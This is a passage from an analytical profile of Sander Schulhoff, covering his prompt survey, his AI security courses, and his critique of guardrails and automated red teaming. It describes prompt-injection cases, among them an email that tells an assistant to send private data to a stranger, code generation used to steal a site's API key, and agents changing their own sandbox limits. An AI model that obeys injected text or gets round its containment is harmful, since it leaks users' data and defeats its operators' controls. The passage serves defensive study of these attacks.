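The evidence is weaker for another conclusion, that automation followed by human revision works best. AI Engineer repeats this conclusion in its profile *Sander Schulhoff*, but it comes from one DSPy prompt that the team modified slightly. On this test set, missing one more post would have lowered the score of DSPy's best prompt by 0.02.

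### Which techniques still help?

Later writers have used the survey mainly as a reference. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, adopts its six families and adds examples from research. Schulhoff told Latent Space that people use the paper to prepare for job interviews. He also said it had received millions of views on social media, of which he could track about 1.5 million.

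A technique's inclusion in the survey is not evidence that it works. Schulhoff and colleagues write that they "make no claims to the validity of the presented techniques". The hosts of Latent Space complained about papers that stretch a single prompt to ten pages, and Schulhoff agreed, citing a paper that mostly tests a longer version of "Let's think step by step".

The models have also changed greatly since the experiments, and developers now train many of them to reason step by step unprompted, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024. That year, Schulhoff said he had expected chain-of-thought prompts to be gone already. He still used them because GPT-4 would occasionally skip the reasoning over thousands of runs. That is a good reason to add a few words to a prompt, but a much weaker one than the large gains that made the technique famous.

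Schulhoff has been most openly skeptical about *role prompting*, such as telling a model that it is a mathematics professor. *The Prompt Report* says this may improve accuracy in some cases. On Latent Space, about two months after the survey's release, he said he was "quite certain" that it doesn't on modern models, though it does help with style. He said he had tried several roles on a couple of thousand MMLU questions, and that a prompt calling the model terrible at math did better than one calling it a Harvard-educated professor. He gave no scores, so his account is more an anecdote than a result. He hoped to add the test to the next version, but the benchmark section of the December 2024 revision doesn't include it.

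Researchers at the Wharton business school have since produced better evidence. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, they found that expert roles don't reliably improve answers to factual questions and sometimes make them worse. One of them, Lennart Meincke, advises against overcomplicating factual prompts. The researchers suggest that organizations would gain more from framing the task well, choosing what information to supply and checking the results.

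In a June 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, Schulhoff said that if he could recommend only one technique, it would be few-shot prompting. This is probably good advice even for much stronger models, because examples show what the user wants, which a model can't always work out by reasoning. However, one of the Latent Space hosts found that his examples kept appearing in the output, and he got better results from a blank template.

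## Courses, public advice on AI security and present roles

Learn Prompting's original guide is still free, and the company funds itself by selling courses. Schulhoff teaches some of them, and in the last few years his subject has shifted from writing prompts to defending AI systems against malicious ones.

### Courses and workshops

One of his early courses, "ChatGPT for Everyone", was also free. He made it around the end of 2023 with Shyamal Anadkat of OpenAI's applied AI team. According to the University of Maryland, its 15 lessons teach people to use ChatGPT as a personal assistant, for example to improve a résumé or make an illustrated children's book. Schulhoff said terminology was one of the harder parts. He collected every definition he could find and kept the ones that seemed reasonable and widely accepted.

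Harvard's *Sander Schulhoff bio* (2024) calls him one of only two people, along with the AI educator Andrew Ng, to partner with OpenAI on a ChatGPT course. The university confirms the partnership, but not that only two people had one. The biography also lists workshops at OpenAI, Microsoft, Stanford, Deloitte and Dropbox. Only the Microsoft workshop comes with any detail: Alex Blanton, who leads an AI community at the company, wrote in a testimonial for Schulhoff's security course that 1,696 people attended.

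The security course began as live classes on the online teaching platform Maven. Schulhoff advertised three four-week cohorts between July and November, each with at most 150 places, on his 2025 sales page, *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass*. The course is now recorded, and people can start it at any time. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass + AIRTP+ Certification* gives the current terms.

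| | Live course, 2025 | Recorded course, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,495 | $1,199, or $839.30 in the Cyber Monday sale |
| Time | 4 to 6 hours a week for four weeks | About 25 hours |
| Teaching | Weekly class with Schulhoff, office hours, guest speakers | 14 videos and written notes |
| Main projects | Introductory challenges, the 2023 contest, a healthcare portal | Introductory challenges, the 2023 contest, the hazards track |

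The recorded course has four parts. The first covers prompt injection, jailbreaking and how AI security differs from ordinary computer security. The second covers the attack techniques from the first HackAPrompt, and the third covers defenses. The fourth covers automated red teaming, instructions hidden in outside content and the problems of measuring attack success. Schulhoff aims the course at security staff, engineers, product managers and executives, and says they need little or no background in AI. Students can then take a 24-hour, open-note exam with 40 questions and two live challenges. Learn Prompting itself issues the certificate, which is valid for two years.

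In December 2025, Schulhoff said the live course ran about once a quarter and that staff from both his organizations now taught it. Maven's *Cohort-based courses* lists a five-week cohort from August 3 to September 4, evidently in 2026. The current Maven version, *AI Red Teaming & AI Security Masterclass*, is self-paced. Krystal Jackson gives the introductory session, which Schulhoff taught in 2025, and David McCarthy leads one on prompt hacking. Learn Prompting's site still lists Schulhoff as the lead instructor, with six guests, but the videos there come from earlier live cohorts.

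He has said more than 1,000 professionals have taken the course. Six cohorts of 150 would total only 900, so his figure probably includes people who took a recorded version or attended larger classes.

### The case against guardrails

Schulhoff set out his view of the AI security business in the Lenny's Podcast episode *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, which Lenny's Newsletter published in December 2025, and in an essay, *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. He objects to automated red teaming software and *guardrails*, two products that vendors often sell together. A guardrail is a separate filter, usually itself a model, that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs.

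Schulhoff describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is partly speculation. A company's head of security hears about prompt injection and calls in a vendor. The vendor's software attacks the company's chatbot and gets it to produce hate speech or bomb instructions. Alarmed, the head of security buys the vendor's guardrail. Schulhoff thinks the test is nearly worthless, because attack software can always find something wrong with a current language model. Most companies also use a model from one of the big labs, so the vendor has only rediscovered a weakness that other companies' chatbots share.

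His first argument against the guardrail is that there are too many possible attacks. He puts the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 at one followed by a million zeros, and any of them could be an attack. Even if a filter caught 99 percent, the number it missed would still be practically infinite. He told the podcast's host, Lenny Rachitsky, that vendors test too few attacks for the 99 percent figure to be "statistically significant".

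This isn't quite right, because the precision of an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. If a vendor could pick 1,000 attacks at random and its filter missed 1 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points, whether the number of possible attacks was a million or had a million zeros.

Attackers try a prompt, see what happens and change it, rather than picking prompts at random. Against a filter that stops 99 percent of prompts, even an attacker who learned nothing from failure would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one of 100 through, if each prompt had the same independent chance.

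Schulhoff's other argument, about how vendors choose their test prompts, is much better. He made the same argument in his study with Nasr and colleagues: a fixed list of attacks, written with other models in mind, makes a filter look stronger than it is. He overstated the study's results a little on the podcast, where he said that people broke every defense in "maybe like 10 to 30 attempts". That is hard to reconcile with the challenge in the study where fewer than one submission in 2,000 worked.

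He also argues that guardrails don't deter anyone, because contestants who met one kept going. But contestants play for prizes and risk nothing, so they are poor evidence of how soon a customer trying an attack out of boredom would give up. The complaints he repeats from unnamed people in the industry are even harder to assess. In the essay, Schulhoff writes that they criticized misleading evaluations and products tested mostly in English, although translating an attack is a well-known trick. On the podcast, he went further and said they had admitted to "fabricating statistics".

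He sums up the problem with the slogan "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." The 2023 version included a "perhaps." He says that someone who fixes a bug in ordinary software can be 99.99 percent sure it is gone, but someone who tries to fix a model can be 99.99 percent sure the problem is still there. The percentages are rhetorical, but the comparison is reasonable. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of code, while a model has no such line, and training it to refuse one wording may leave many others that work.

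### What he tells companies to do

Schulhoff tells most companies to do nothing. If a chatbot only answers questions and can see only the data of the person using it, an attacker gains very little by tricking it. The attacker could get offensive text from ChatGPT instead, or fake a screenshot. Schulhoff accepts that the company might be embarrassed, but doesn't think a guardrail would prevent that.

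In one of his own examples, embarrassment led a company to shut down its chatbot. The company promoted remote work and ran the bot on Twitter, where people got it to threaten the president. The bot was posting in public under the company's name, though, which already makes it more than a simple chatbot.

For systems that can do more, he says to assume that a user can extract any data the AI can reach and make it take any action open to it, in any order. The company should therefore restrict what the AI can read and do. This resembles *AI control*, a field Schulhoff discussed on the podcast, in which researchers study how to get useful work out of an AI while assuming it is malicious.

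His advice on code draws on the case of MathGPT, a website that solved math problems by having GPT-3 write a program for each one and running it on the same server as the site. An attacker asked for a program that would reveal the site's secrets, obtained the key to its OpenAI account, and reported the flaw responsibly. If the site had run the programs in a container, an isolated environment with nothing worth stealing, the attacker would have gained very little.

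He also recommends logging inputs and outputs, and including someone on the team who understands both AI and conventional security. In his experience, security specialists often review a system without considering what would happen if someone tricked the model. He is less keen on having a person approve every risky action, which he grants helps for now, because he expects customers to want agents that finish a job without asking for approval.

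Restrictions can also fail. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security who contributes to the software security project OWASP. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands they needed. In other cases, an agent's own output changed the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain it. Schulhoff's advice is still sound, but his description of the container fix as "completely secure" is too strong.

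### The email example and CaMeL

Schulhoff's main example is an assistant with access to someone's inbox. The user asks for a summary of today's emails, and one of them contains an order to send private information to a stranger. Writing the summary requires only permission to read the emails. If the system grants only that permission before the assistant opens the first email, the assistant can't carry out the order.

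Suppose the user asks the assistant to read today's emails and forward anything operational, such as a notice about the fire alarms, to the head of operations. The assistant needs permission to read and send email, and together these permissions are enough for the attack, because the assistant can forward the same messages to the stranger.

Schulhoff presented this as an account of CaMeL, a Google design, and said that CaMeL "can't really help" with the second request. The example shows the limits of simple permissions well, but CaMeL doesn't work that way. On February 10, 2026, he added a note to his essay saying that the passage mischaracterizes the original version of CaMeL and that this type of attack fails against it. The podcast contains the same mistake.

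CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, divides the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the first takes the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second extracts information from untrusted text, such as the emails, but can't give the first model instructions. A conventional program then carries out the plan. It labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against a policy before every action.

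For the forwarding request, the plan might be to fetch today's emails, have the second model pick out the operational ones, and forward those to the head of operations. A malicious email can't add another recipient, because the first model wrote the plan without seeing it. If a task required taking an address from an email, the label would show where the address came from, and the policy could block its use. The attacker might still get the second model to classify a junk email as operational, but sending junk to the head of operations is much less harmful than sending the inbox to a stranger.

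The weakness Schulhoff described does exist in cruder systems. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that with ordinary sandboxing, if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected prompt can make it send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL's checks on each action are meant to prevent this.

CaMeL is still hard to adopt, as Schulhoff complained, because a company often has to rebuild its application around it and someone has to write the policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which makes it difficult to guarantee in advance where data will flow. Even so, Schulhoff was less favorable to designs of this kind in his podcast interview than in his own research, where the team expected its attacks to fail against them.

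### Do guardrails do nothing?

"Guardrails don't work" is a fair summary if the attacker is determined, but many attackers just paste in something they found online, and a filter can be useful against them. In a study Schulhoff co-wrote, Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks succeeded in none of the scenarios that human contestants later beat, so the defended systems held up against people who don't adapt.

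Although Schulhoff says guardrails don't work, he conceded to Rachitsky that one kind, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, has made it much harder to get information about chemical, biological and similar weapons out of its Claude models. The classifiers screen what users type and what the model writes. He added, without giving data, that people can still get through in under an hour. He thinks such topics are easier to defend because the rule is never to discuss them, whereas an email agent has to send some messages and refuse others.

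Another response is to combine defenses. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, largely shares Schulhoff's pessimism about any single filter. It warns that a detector that does 10 percent better on a fixed test is typically no harder to evade in practice. It proposes using several detectors that work in unrelated ways, so that an attacker has to fool all of them with the same text. Schulhoff considers running many guardrails impractical because managing them would take time away from the product.

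A public test without any guardrail offers evidence against his pessimism. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting anyone to email an assistant called Fiu and try to make it reveal a secret file. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of instructions against prompt injection, a kind of defense that Schulhoff calls "the worst of the worst". More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some of them in other languages or posing as urgent security requests, but the secret never leaked.

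The conditions made attacking harder, though. Fiu was instructed not to reply because replies cost too much, so attackers mostly couldn't see what had nearly worked. It also processed emails in batches at first, so one obvious attack led it to treat the rest as suspect. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that this looked like a security exercise. Irarrázaval says that an attack over 20 back-and-forth emails would be more dangerous than 20 single attempts.

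If all 6,000 emails had been independent tries, the result would suggest an attack success rate below about one in 2,000. That is excellent for one person's assistant but less reassuring for a product that millions of people use, and contestants in 2025 beat a defense with an attack success rate about that low. The test is better evidence that models have become harder to trick than that they are safe. Irarrázaval came away less worried about prompt injection but still wouldn't trust an agent with arbitrary permissions.

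Schulhoff also has a commercial interest in the argument. He tells companies to educate their staff and not to buy guardrails, and he sells a course that teaches AI security. He advertised the course in both the podcast and the essay, and in the essay he also offered private red teaming and security advice from HackAPrompt. He was open about this, joking to Rachitsky that "we actually want to scare people into not buying stuff". His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, and the experimental results don't depend on him.

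The course fits his advice less well than it used to. In the essay he says that testing a model by itself makes sense only for leading labs, and that other companies should test where the model connects to their software. In 2025 the course's third project was a healthcare portal, which sounds like that kind of test. The third project is now HackAPrompt's hazards track, where students try to get dangerous information out of a model.

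### Three forecasts for 2026

On the podcast, Schulhoff predicted that within a year, maybe six months, there would be a "market correction" in which revenue "completely dries up" for companies selling guardrails and automated red teaming. On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy one such company, Promptfoo, and build its automated testing into Frontier, its platform for business agents. OpenAI said that over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo's tools. Investors had reportedly valued Promptfoo at $86 million in July 2025, according to Kovacs in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. The purchase price is not public. The training company SANS has since described Promptfoo as acquired, so the purchase has probably gone through.

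One sale can't show what happened to a whole market, and Schulhoff had already pointed out that large firms were buying these startups despite their low revenue. But he was thinking of conventional security companies that didn't know better, and OpenAI presumably does. The deal is evidence that automated red teaming has some value to businesses. It provides little evidence about guardrails and none of a collapse.

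His second forecast, that nobody would make significant progress on robustness, has proved more accurate. Poireault reports that in June 2026 Fogel still called prompt injection unsolved, because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text as one continuous sequence, with no reliable way to enforce which part has authority. Fogel works for a security company, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Whether there has been significant progress is more debatable, given how well Fiu held up. Schulhoff seems right that the problem would remain, but he may have underestimated how much harder attacks would become to carry out.

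Schulhoff's third forecast was that tricked agents would start to cause real harm. He had few clear cases when he made it. When Rachitsky brought up a researcher who had turned ServiceNow's agents against each other, Schulhoff said it might be the first case he had heard of with actual damage. He also mentioned a web page that made Perplexity's Comet browser give away a user's data, but in the essay he wrote that such problems had not yet occurred "in the wild". According to Poireault's account of Fogel's talk, Fogel explained how an injection can now set off a chain of real actions but named no victim. The forecast remains open, and it is hard to score because Schulhoff didn't say how much harm would count.

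### Roles in late 2026

Schulhoff is chief executive of both Learn Prompting and HackAPrompt. Both titles appear on Learn Prompting's home page, which advertises a sale ending on December 4, 2026, and in AI Engineer's *Bio, Work & Ideas*. Fady Yanni is Learn Prompting's chief operating officer. Besides the security course, Learn Prompting sells subscriptions to its other courses for $39 a month or $249 a year. It also trains companies' staff.

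He has a third venture, which neither biography mentions. Y Combinator's *InventoryQuant* page lists him as the founder and only team member of a San Francisco startup that automates inventories for insurance claims. The startup was in the accelerator's winter 2026 group. In his profile there, he writes about the guide and the contest in the past tense and says he is "currently building" InventoryQuant. This may help explain why his security course now uses recordings and other teachers.

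His fellowship at MATS, a research training program in AI safety, has probably ended. MATS names him as the fellow on *The Attacker Moves Second*, and in December 2025 he said he had been in the program for a couple of months. The main program lasts 12 weeks in Berkeley, California. Some fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months in London, so he could still be in the program only if he received one of the longest extensions.
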